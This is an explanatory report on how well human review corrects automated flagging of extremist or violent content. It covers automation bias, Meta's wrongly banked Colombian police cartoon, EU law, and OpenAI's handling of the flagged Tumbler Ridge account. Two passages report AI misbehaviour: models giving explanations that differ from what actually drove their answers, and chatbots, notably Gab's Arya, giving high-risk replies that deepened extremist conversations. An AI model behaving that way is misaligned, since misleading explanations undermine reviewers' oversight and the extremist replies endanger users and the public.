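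An organisation can't judge its reviewers by how often they overrule the program unless it also knows how often the program is wrong. The independent reviewer has to reject 94% of the program's flags to reach even 15% precision. The deferential reviewer rejects only half of them, but a manager might still take that figure as proof that the human check works.

Even after the independent reviewer's check, about six innocent people remain flagged for each real concern. If a colleague of equal ability reread these 585 accounts, about 77 correct flags and 25 false ones would be left, and precision would be 75%. But this assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. The innocent accounts still flagged after one careful reading are likely to be the most misleading, such as that of an academic who quotes propaganda at length, and the colleague may misjudge them too. The first review has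 the same problem, because people who easily recognise a random innocent account may struggle with those the program wrongly flagged.

Automation bias is one reason reviewers defer to a system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may act on a system's bad advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. Many review screens let reviewers confirm a flag with one button but require a form to reject it, which could discourage corrections in the same way.

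The bias's effect on professionals is less certain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the answer, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. Evidence of the bias was much weaker among experts doing something close to their own job. Experienced counter-terrorism analysts may therefore do better than crowdworkers. But they have a reason to defer to the classifier that the crowdworkers did not, because an analyst who dismisses a flag may be blamed if the flagged person later attacks someone.

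### Is "human in the loop" a misleading phrase?

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop". In a robotic control loop, a sensor reports what a machine is doing, a controller sends an instruction, and the sensor reports the result. A human supervisor can join this loop, see the effect of each command and correct it. A decision about a post has no such loop, because information goes in, a verdict comes out, and often nobody learns whether it was right.

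Wilson and colleagues accept the phrase "human in the loop" for systems that learn from people's feedback, but they point out that such learning does not give people oversight of individual decisions. In a working detector, the phrase could describe someone who spends an hour reading each account or someone who approves a thousand flags in a morning. Wilson and colleagues compare this vagueness to greenwashing, because it lets an organisation claim that a system is safe, or that it satisfies rules on human oversight, without showing that the person makes any difference.

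The experiments support much of this. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that adding a person to a better-performing AI usually made its results worse, and the two reviewers in the example would both count as humans in the loop. But Wilson and colleagues go too far when they infer from it that better models may lead to worse outcomes, because the losses were relative to the AI alone. In the hotel-review task, the combination was still 14 percentage points more accurate than people without help. A better AI might have increased that gain while also leaving the combination further behind the AI alone.

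People also had a measurable effect in some of the other experiments. Crowdworkers made the Wikipedia model more precise, and the moderators in *LLM-C3MOD* did much better than GPT-4o on posts on which the models disagreed. The best reply to the objection is therefore to replace the phrase with details of what the reviewer sees, whether they see it before or after the program's verdict, whether they can overturn that verdict, and how many correct and false flags survive the review. Nobody appears to have published those counts for a working radicalisation detector. Until someone does, a police force that defends its detector by saying that a person checks every flag is open to the charge of humanwashing.

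### Checking a language model's analysis

Relins and Birks (2026) make a different objection, aimed at the police, in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. They think human review can work for narrow AI, which does one defined task and has a known error rate. Such a program might give an account a risk score. An officer can then add facts the program lacked, without needing to repeat the calculation.

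A general-purpose language model can do the officer's own work. It might read two years of someone's messages and write a persuasive page on why they are moving towards violence. To find a mistake, the officer has to know the right analysis already or work it out from the messages, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that a force can save all of that work or oversee the model properly, but not both. They recommend that police pause operational use of such models until there are suitable methods for evaluating them.

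The objection is weak for single posts. Half of the comments in Google's dataset were 11 words or fewer, so a rater who checks the model's verdict repeats only seconds of work, and saves time on the comments they never have to open. Relins and Birks would still class Google's system as general-purpose AI, because they apply the term to the underlying model, whatever the task. But Thomas and colleagues restricted its output to yes or no and measured its errors against 20,000 labelled comments, so its accuracy on that task could be measured just as a narrow classifier's could.

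The objection is much stronger for whole accounts, and none of the experiments resolves it. The most practical reply is that checking evidence can be easier than finding it. If a model must link each claim to a message, an officer can read 20 cited messages instead of 4,000 and check whether the model invented a quotation or missed a joke. The officer would still not see what the model left out, such as a later message in which the person rejected violence. The officer could search for such messages, or ask a separate model to argue that the person is harmless, but neither method is guaranteed to find them.

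A force could also have officers analyse a random sample of accounts without seeing the model's page, then compare the conclusions. Checking one account in 20 would preserve most of the time saved and show roughly how often officers and the model disagree. The force would still not know which of the unchecked analyses were wrong. That might be acceptable for deciding which accounts to read first, but an officer should read the messages before opening a police file.

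The objection also applies to explanations. The British investigators whom Nowack and colleagues interviewed wanted a short report with each flag. Relins and Birks cite research showing that the reasons a model gives often differ from the factors that produced its answer. A fluent report could therefore make reviewers defer more to the model without making the flag any easier to check. Highlighted passages, like those in Google's pilot, are safer because they direct the rater back to the original text.

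### Letting the person judge first

One way to reduce deference is to hide the program's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. The decision stands unless the two verdicts differ, in which case another reviewer looks at the post. Thomas and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for catching raters' mistakes, in which a majority of human raters decides disputed cases.

*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) tested a person-first design on a different task. Participants wrote notes like those that users of X attach to misleading posts, received feedback, and then revised them. The feedback was supportive, neutral or argumentative, and was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. In a second experiment, 1,354 people rated the notes before and after revision. How much the notes improved depended on the kind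 of feedback and on how actively the writers engaged with it. This result may not carry over to radicalisation detection, because a note can be partly improved, while a reviewer who has called an account harmless can only keep or reverse that verdict.

Having people judge first does not solve the problem of scale. They cannot read a million accounts, so the program still has to select the 10,094 they see. Reviewers then know that the program flagged every account in their queue, even if the screen hides the score. Managers could tell reviewers that more than 99 in 100 flags are wrong, which fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s suggestion that users should have accurate expectations of a system. Some reviewers might then reject too many flags, and careless rejection would be hard to notice because only 95 flags are correct.

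Managers could detect both tendencies by adding accounts whose correct verdict they already know, some harmless and some of real concern. Randomly chosen unflagged accounts would not be enough, because only five of the 989,906 accounts the program did not flag are of real concern. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none of them.

Researchers could test these designs by adapting the preregistered experiment in *ComplLLM* (2026). Its participants judged whether a chatbot's replies were toxic, either with no help, with a list of features that software had found in the conversation, or with only an AI label. A version for radicalisation would use extremist posts and professional analysts, and would add a condition in which analysts saw the label only after giving their own verdict. It would also have to score the classifier on its own and include far more harmless posts than extremist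 ones.

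## Wrongly removed posts: Meta's image bank and the European rules on human review

In most of the experiments on joint judgement, a person looked at a post before anyone acted on it. On a large platform, software often removes the post first, and a person reads it only if the author appeals. An appeal is still a shared decision, because the software makes the first decision, the author disputes it and a reviewer makes the final one. It also involves the author, who knows why they shared the post. But an appeal works only if the author notices the removal and objects, and the platform acts on what its reviewers find.

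The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) documents a case in which Meta's reviewers mostly got the answer right but the company failed to use it. The Board is an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations do not. The case is close to radicalisation detection because the policy Meta applied also covers terrorist groups. However, the software searched for copies of an image that Meta had linked to organised crime, and did not assess whether anyone was becoming radicalised.

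### How the cartoon entered the bank

In September 2020, during widespread protests after a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment on someone else's post. It imitated the crest of the National Police and showed three officers beating and kicking a person on the ground. Meta translated the caption as "National Police – Republic of Colombia – Baton and Kick".

According to the Board's decision, the comment had been online for 16 months when Meta removed it in January 2022. It had three views, no reactions and no reports from users.

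1. A human reviewer wrongly entered the cartoon in a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that Meta's software looks for. This bank was for criminal organisations, a category within the Dangerous Individuals and Organizations policy.
2. The software found copies of the cartoon on the platform, including the Colombian user's old comment, and removed them.
3. The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason, deciding that the cartoon broke its Violence and Incitement policy instead.
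4. Across all the removed copies, users made 215 appeals, and reviewers granted 210 of them.
5. The removals and successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers at around the time the comment disappeared. A month later, when the Board raised the case, the cartoon was still in the bank.
6. Meta then decided that the cartoon had broken neither policy. It restored the comment, reversed all the remaining removals and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts.

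Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank under this policy. But it also blamed this image's entry on "a human reviewer", and the Board did not explain in its decision how one person's mistake was enough. Perhaps both reviewers misread the violent picture in the same way.

Meta later accepted that all 215 removals were wrong. Reviewers reversed 98% of them on appeal, even though the software had already flagged the image as a violation, so automation bias was not the main problem here. Meta kept removing the cartoon despite these 210 reversals.

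### Why the appeals did not correct the bank

An image bank stores hashes, which are strings of data that a program calculates from each image. The program also hashes every image it scans and compares the result with the stored hashes. Cryptographic hashes, like those that protect one German CSO's screenshots, would not match if someone had cropped the copy or saved it at a lower quality. Platforms can catch such copies with a perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same as long as the picture looks nearly the same.

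Suppose each fingerprint is a row of 256 ones and zeros, and two images match if no more than 30 digits differ. A blurred copy of the cartoon might differ from the original in eight digits, so it would match. An unrelated photograph would differ in about 128, as two random rows would. Raising the limit catches more altered copies but eventually catches different pictures too.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American civil liberties group, inferred from Meta's description that the bank held fingerprints of material already identified as violating the policy and was not a tool for detecting new examples. Unlike a classifier, a bank of this kind only finds further copies of known images, and it has no information about what an image means or why somebody posted it.

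A bank can therefore cause wrongful removals if the program matches two different pictures or if a person adds a picture that should not be there. The cartoon was wrongly added. The matching worked as Meta intended, and better matching would have removed even more copies.

A successful appeal changes the record of one post but not the separate entry in the image bank. Unless the two are connected, the program can remove a post identical to one a reviewer has restored. Meta's alert connected them, but nobody acted on it. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing the entry.

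An automatic rule would have been more reliable. The software could, for instance, suspend any entry after five successful appeals if they made up more than half of the appeals so far. At the cartoon's success rate, that would probably have taken five or six appeals. The rule would not have prevented every wrongful removal, because a scan of old posts can remove many copies before the first author complains. But suspending an entry stops all further removals based on it. A classifier's mistake is much harder to correct cleanly because it isn't stored in a single entry.

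If an entry is suspended, a real piece of terrorist propaganda might circulate again while somebody reviews it. Organised supporters could try to trigger the rule by filing many appeals, although they would also have to persuade the reviewers. A platform could reduce the risk by continuing to match new copies but sending them to a person while the entry is in doubt.

### What the Board recommended and what Meta accepted

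The Board recommended that Meta recheck banked images that are often appealed, and often successfully. It also recommended that Meta set a time limit for removing wrong entries once it has identified them for review, and publish the rate of mistaken entries for each content policy.

Meta replied on the page *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, which it last updated in June 2023. The company agreed to carry out the first recommendation "in part", because different teams run the banks and some had better auditing systems than others. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a cluster of images after a small number of successful appeals, much like the rule suggested above. Teams also move harmless images into "ignore" banks so that the software leaves future copies alone.

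On the second recommendation, Meta said that for some established banks its staff already identified entries with many appeals within 48 hours. It would set limits for each bank and share them with the Board, rather than adopt a universal one. Forty-eight hours would have been much shorter than the month or more that the cartoon stayed in the bank after the alert. However, Meta had told the Board that this bank had an active alert for successful appeals at the time, so a written procedure is not strong evidence that staff follow it.

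Meta declined to publish error rates in the form the Board wanted. It argued that a figure for one bank could mislead people because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the bank's error rate alone. It is a less convincing reason to withhold both that rate and the share of mistakes corrected later, especially after a case in which the later steps failed. Outsiders need both figures to tell whether the safeguards work.

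The company had also barred the Board from revealing how many copies of the cartoon it had removed, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The Board called the removals "extremely disproportionate" based on a total that its readers cannot see.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) deals with terrorist content online and has applied since 7 June 2022. It did not yet apply when the cartoon was removed, and the cartoon was not terrorist content. The regulation covers services that store material for users and make it available to the public in the EU, but not private messages. It defines terrorist content as material that incites or threatens terrorist offences, recruits people for them or gives instructions for them.

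The regulation does not count material as terrorist content if someone publishes it for journalism, education, art, research or the prevention of terrorism. It also exempts polemical views in public debate. It calls for an assessment of the publisher's "true purpose", which cannot be determined by matching a picture against an image bank, because a recruiter and a reporter may post the same picture.

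A national authority can order a service to remove an item within one hour. The duty of human review belongs to a separate rule for services that an authority has found to be "exposed" to terrorist content, for example because they have received two or more final removal orders in 12 months. Such a service must take specific measures against terrorist content, but it may choose the measures and need not use automated tools. If it does use technical measures, Article 5 requires safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to keep it from removing innocent material.

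Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, applied this procedure to some of the largest platforms, which have their European headquarters in Ireland. In 2024, it found that TikTok, X, and Meta's Facebook and Instagram were exposed (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). The platforms must now report to it every year on their measures. According to a recital, authorities should check whether a service that uses automation has the capacity for human oversight.

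Article 5 does not require a person to read each post before its removal. A company could argue that it complies by checking a sample of removals and letting people appeal. This arrangement may even be best for exact copies of an execution video, which moderators should not have to watch hundreds of times. It is much weaker for a new post that a classifier has flagged because of its wording.

Article 10 requires a service to let authors challenge removals that result from its specific measures. If a removal was unjustified, the service must restore the post without undue delay. It must tell the author the outcome within two weeks and give reasons if it rejects the complaint. The article does not require a person to make the decision.

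The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 general law on online platforms, fills this gap. Under Article 20, platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The article covers removals under a company's own rules as well as removals of illegal material. This matters because, according to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. Still, "supervision" is almost as vague as "human in the loop", so the law is also open to the objection that human review may be nominal.

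These rules would not necessarily have removed the cartoon from the bank. The complaint procedure concerns the complainant's own post, and Meta's reviewers had already restored 210 such posts. A regulator could use Article 5 to go further, since a safeguard is hardly "effective" if it keeps deleting an image that the platform's reviewers have repeatedly cleared. The regulator could ask each exposed platform how many successful appeals it takes to suspend a bank entry, and how long a suspended entry waits for review.

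### What appeal figures leave out

The regulation also requires platforms to publish the number and outcome of complaints. X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists 15 removal orders, which led X to remove or block 12 posts and three accounts. It also lists 4,351 complaints, of which X granted 450. These complaints concern X's own policy on violent and hateful entities in the EU, so they do not show how often the authorities' orders were wrong. X does not state how many posts or accounts it removed under that policy.

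Its success rate is very different from the cartoon's and from the Commission's figure for all moderation complaints under the Digital Services Act.

| | Appeals | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the Colombian cartoon | 215 | 210 | 98% |
| X's policy on violent and hateful entities, EU, 2025 | 4,351 | 450 | 10% |
| All moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act | 165 million | about 50 million | 30% |

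The 10% success rate could mean that X rarely makes mistakes about violent groups. It could also mean that its reviewers defer to the original decision, or that many people appeal with weak cases. The table is not enough to tell, because the success rate depends on who appeals and how well the reviewers judge, as well as on how many removals were wrong.

A reinstatement rate, the share of all removals that a platform reverses, has a more predictable fault. It understates the share of removals that were wrong when few innocent users appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts as extremist and 2,000 of them are innocent. Reviewers receive appeals for 100 of the innocent posts and restore 90. They also receive 80 appeals against correct removals and reject them all. The platform can accurately report that it reversed only 0.9% of its removals, although 20% were wrong. The success rate of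 appeals, 50%, doesn't match the error rate either.

In general, if reviewers never restore a post that the platform was right to remove:

reinstatement rate = share of removals that are wrong × share of those authors who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

The three factors in the example are 20%, 5% and 90%. The reinstatement rate equals the error rate only if everyone whose post was wrongly removed appeals and wins.

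People may not appeal because they have abandoned the account or do not think a comment with three views is worth the effort. Someone whom a platform has accused of supporting terrorism may prefer not to draw more attention to themselves. Sometimes people cannot appeal, since Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* states that they can do so "unless there are extreme safety concerns". The report's figures on dangerous organisations also leave out organised crime, so they would not have covered the bank containing the cartoon.

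Under-reporting may be worse in some communities than in others. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, found from research and expert interviews that the moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. If the people most often flagged by mistake also trust appeals less, the figures will miss the most errors in the communities where errors are most common. The size of this effect cannot be measured from interviews.

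The remedy is to have qualified people judge a random sample of removals without knowing whether the author appealed. In the example, a sample of 500 would contain about 100 innocent posts, enough to estimate their share fairly precisely. The regulation does not require platforms to draw such a sample. The Commission's evaluation, due by June 2024, might have examined how well the safeguards work, but Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* records that in February 2026 the Commission was still promising to conclude it.

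In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta states that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram worldwide in a quarter. Meta calls this "enforcement precision", but the figure is less reassuring than it looks because it is a share of all content, not of removals. Suppose users produce 200 billion items and Meta removes one billion, 150 million of them by mistake. Those mistakes are 0.075% of all content but 15% of removals. The error rate among removals could also be far lower, so the figure is of very little use for judging whether a removed post deserved removal.

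### Meta's reviewers in 2025 and 2026

Human review also depends on how many people a platform employs to do it. In January 2025, Meta stopped scanning for less severe violations but kept its automated searches for terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, according to BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. Meta therefore still searched for terrorist content without waiting for users to report it.

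Meta then began to hand the reviewers' work to AI as well. In March 2026 it announced that it would use systems built on large language models more widely and rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its moderators, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). In the announcement, quoted by RTÉ, Meta assigned the AI repetitive work such as reviewing graphic content. People would continue to handle higher-level decisions. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* lists account appeals and reports to the police as examples. According to Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*, a Romanian report on the same plans, staff also design, train and evaluate the AI systems.

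Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI was doing about half of Meta's content review by June 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, says Meta wants AI to handle more than 90% of review requests for some types of content by the end of the year, which is a narrower plan than replacing 90% of the staff. Neither figure is specific to terrorist content, where the split between AI and human review could be quite different.

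Meta says that in its tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. This would be a useful gain, but the figures are averages from the company's own tests, and the models could still do poorly in a particular language or on political satire like the cartoon.

Some employees dispute that the systems are ready. One told the Financial Times that the systems still removed harmless posts and had too little oversight for such a fast rollout. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that staff told the Guardian in November 2026 that mistakes had become harder to correct. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. These accounts come from a few insiders whose colleagues had lost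 their jobs, and they include no error counts. They are still relevant to how quickly anyone corrects a mistake after a post's author reports it, which Meta's accuracy tests don't show.

The change matters most for appeals against the removal of single posts, like the one the Colombian user lost. Meta has listed appeals against disabled accounts among the tasks for humans, but reports of its plans do not mention ordinary post appeals. If a language model removes a post and a similar model advises on the appeal, the second may repeat the first one's mistake, as the copies of GPT-4o often did in *LLM-C3MOD*. In the EU, the Digital Services Act does not allow Meta to leave the complaint to the second model alone. Elsewhere, Meta can decide how much human review an appeal gets.

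### Police detectors under the AI Act

The rules for platforms do not cover a police force that runs its own detector, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 may, depending on what the detector does. Annex III of the Act lists "high-risk" uses, including police systems that assess a person's risk of offending or profile people during the detection or investigation of crimes. A program that ranks account holders by how likely they are to support terrorism would probably count as high-risk. A program that only finds copies of a known propaganda video probably would not, because it does not assess people.

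Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These requirements are more specific than the "human oversight and verification" in the terrorist-content regulation, but they do not specify how many flags a person must read or how long to spend on each.

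Some detectors fall outside these duties. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence agency might run the same program without meeting them. The Act also does not bind British police forces. Article 5, by contrast, forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Until December 2027, a police force that buys a detector can choose whether to meet these duties.

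It has good reason to do so, because it will not receive the kind of warning that Meta ignored. Facebook users could see that the cartoon they had posted was gone, and 215 of them objected. People flagged by a police program rarely find out, so a bad rule or a wrong entry could keep producing false positives unless the force looks for these mistakes itself.

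## The ChatGPT account OpenAI flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The company banned the account but decided not to contact the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself.

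This case concerns threats of violence, and there is no need to assume she held any extremist ideology. The case is relevant to radicalisation detection because software flagged a person, staff reviewed the flag, and people then disputed what to do.

### What OpenAI confirmed and what others claim

Soon after the shooting, OpenAI confirmed that its systems for detecting misuse, including the furthering of violence, had flagged the account about eight months earlier (Seal, 2026). The company said it had considered referring the case to the police but decided that it did not meet the threshold because there was no credible or imminent planning. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, after the shooting. OpenAI has also said that Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban. It did not know about that account until after the attack (Bond, 2026).

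The Wall Street Journal made the internal debate public, citing anonymous sources. They said that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, that about a dozen employees discussed her account, and that some of them urged senior managers to alert the Canadian police. A company spokeswoman told the newspaper that the standard was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

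British Columbia makes stronger claims in the lawsuit it filed in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The province accuses the company of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. It also says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. But the province's account of the debate relies on the Journal's reporting and on whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), so it only partly corroborates the newspaper.

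Victims and their families, who are suing separately, allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people". Thirty complaints filed in September also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself.

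In every version of events, the software found the account and people took the flag seriously, so automation bias was not the problem. If the families are right, the employees who had read the chats wanted to call the police, but people less familiar with the evidence made the final decision.

### When to call the police

A referral rule has to weigh two costs. A wrong referral may bring a frightening police visit, a lasting record and a loss of privacy to someone who would never have hurt anybody. A missed case may end in deaths. Let p be the probability that a user will attack someone, C_false the cost of a wrong referral and C_missed the cost of a missed case. On average, referring the user costs (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing costs p × C_missed. Referral is the cheaper choice when

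p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed case and a wrong referral were equally bad, the threshold for referral would be 50%. If a missed case is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. Of the people who only just reach that threshold, 99 in 100 would not have attacked anyone. Better software would not change this figure, because it follows from how much worse one considers a missed attack than a wrong referral.

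Suppose reviewers sort 11,110 flagged users by risk. They give 10 users a 50% chance of attacking someone, 100 users a 10% chance, 1,000 users a 2% chance and 10,000 users a 0.1% chance. If these estimates are right, about 45 of the users will attack. The last column below counts each wrong referral as 1 and each missed attacker as 99.

| Refer users above | People referred | Would attack | Would not attack | Attackers missed | Total cost |
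|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 3,965 |
| 5% | 110 | 15 | 95 | 30 | 3,065 |
| 1% | 1,110 | 35 | 1,075 | 10 | 2,065 |
| 0% (everyone) | 11,110 | 45 | 11,065 | 0 | 11,065 |

Lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% catches 20 more attackers and refers 980 more harmless people to the police. This is worthwhile if a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a wrong referral, but not if it is 30 times as bad. People can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about the threshold, because they weigh the two errors differently.

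The formula also requires a more precise estimate of risk than a reviewer can make. Someone who reads several days of violent scenarios can't reliably tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, although the difference determines whether the police are called. Because attacks are rare, it is also hard to check such estimates against what happened later.

The formula also assumes that a referral prevents the attack. If the police would stop only half of the attackers referred to them, a referral does half as much good, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. British Columbia's claim about a single telephone call depends on what the RCMP would have done with the information. Each wrong referral probably does more harm as the number of referrals grows, because officers who receive a thousand poor leads have less time for the good ones.

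OpenAI's own standard does not contain a number. It requires a threat to be both credible, meaning likely to be carried out, and imminent, meaning likely to happen soon. A user might be very likely to attack someone next year and still not meet the imminence requirement. The shooting came eight months after the flag, so OpenAI could have been right in June 2025 that no attack was imminent and still have made a serious mistake. An imminence requirement makes sense for emergency calls, which police have to answer within minutes, but it is harder to justify for an enquiry that an officer could make over several weeks.

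### Warnings about false positives

Lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. This was a poor reason if the company was worried about its workload or reputation. But reporting thousands of users would also affect those users. If thousands had written similar things, a rule that covered Van Rootselaar would have covered them too, and nearly all of them would have been harmless.

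Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expected stricter reporting to lead to more wrongful flags. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalled that automatic reporting of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their child in the bath. No-fly lists have also barred innocent people, who then struggled to get their names removed. He said any detector of violent intent needs a threshold for deciding whether a user is role-playing, discussing a fantasy or possibly serious.

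Chatbot conversations make this judgement especially hard, because people use ChatGPT to write thrillers, ask about the news and vent anger they will never act on. Reactions to a public post may show how others understood it, but the only reactions in a private chat are the chatbot's replies, which may just be continuing a fictional story.

A better detector can reduce wrong flags without missing more cases. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse images. According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, the company's internal tests suggested that it would cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones. Flagged images would therefore be about twice as likely to contain abuse. A similar gain would be much harder for violence, because abuse is visible in an image, whereas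 a chat contains only uncertain signs of what someone will do later.

### OpenAI's new referral policy

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April 2026 for not alerting the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the same month, describes the company's procedure. Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools flag an account or conversation. Trained staff then read it in context and dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a closer investigation that uses structured risk criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

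These words are almost the same as the ones OpenAI used to explain its decision about Van Rootselaar. The main difference is in how reviewers apply them. The criteria now allow for users who pose such a risk without stating the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI has said it would have reported Van Rootselaar's account under the updated rules. Outsiders cannot check this without the detailed criteria and the chats.

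Users can appeal against enforcement decisions such as bans, but a successful appeal can't withdraw information the police have already received. Whether the appeal comes before or after the referral to police therefore matters more than whether it comes before or after the removal of a post.

By March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had told OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and the company had been asked to check whether it should have reported previously flagged users to the RCMP. Such a review is useful because it can find missed cases, which normally stay hidden. It would be more useful if OpenAI published how many old cases met the new standard, since that would show how far the threshold had moved.

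On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the announcement does not break the figure down by outcome or place, or give one for an earlier quarter. The total alone is little help in judging the quality of the decisions, because 200 referrals would include two attackers if one referred user in 100 would have attacked someone, and 40 if one in five would have.

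OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then an update every six months. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* mentions that the report will include anonymised examples and data. To show whether the threshold is sensible, OpenAI would have to publish how many accounts its software flagged, how many a person read, how many it referred and how often the police found a real danger. It would also need someone to follow up a sample of the users it chose not to refer.

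Other changes involve less human judgement. OpenAI said ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause the account after several such chats. A mistake here would interrupt a novelist's conversation, so a low threshold is easier to defend than for a police referral. But ending the chat also removes a chance to persuade the user to seek help.

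### Sending people to support services

Besides banning a worrying user or reporting them to the police, a company can direct them to a helpline, a counsellor or a service for people drawn to violence. The same formula gives a much lower threshold for offering this support. Suppose a wrong offer of support does one hundredth as much harm as a wrong police referral, and support would prevent one attack in five. If a missed attack is again 99 times as harmful as a wrong police referral, the threshold falls to about 0.05%. The company would offer support to all 11,110 users in the example but refer only 1,110 to the police.

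The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a charity that studies extremism, recommends this kind of intermediate response. In ISD's July report, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) call for referral routes "below the threshold of imminent harm" and a separate law that narrowly defines when a company may or must contact the authorities. They also warn that closing an account without doing anything else can merely delay harm, because the user may move to another chatbot, although Van Rootselaar did not have to change services.

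ISD's research is related to radicalisation detection, but it tested how chatbots reply, not whether software can identify dangerous users. ISD analysts held conversations with ten systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The prompts represented someone new to extremist ideas, someone who already believed them, and someone thinking about action. The analysts then coded about 1,800 responses by type and rated their risk from one to five.

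About one in 30 responses from mainstream systems was high-risk. The average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, and replies did not become much more protective as the prompts moved towards action. Gab.ai's Arya, a fringe chatbot, gave 162 high-risk responses out of 180, far more than any other system. Anthropic's Claude was the only system that consistently calmed conversations while recognising broader signs of radicalisation.

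These results give reason to doubt that a chatbot will offer good support by default, particularly late in a long conversation, though Claude's results suggest that good support is possible. Because the analysts were role-playing, the study could not measure whether a real person would have become less hostile or contacted a service. Dukić and colleagues therefore recommend independently evaluated pilots, developed with people who do prevention work.

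Under rules OpenAI announced in November 2026, when a user seeks sexual material involving children, ChatGPT removes the flagged conversation, pauses the user's access for 24 hours and points them to specialist services. If the user keeps breaking the rules, OpenAI may close the account and report them to the police. This approach might suit someone whose chats about violence are disturbing but vague. It would be a poor response to a user who has named a victim and a date, because that user can ignore the referral.

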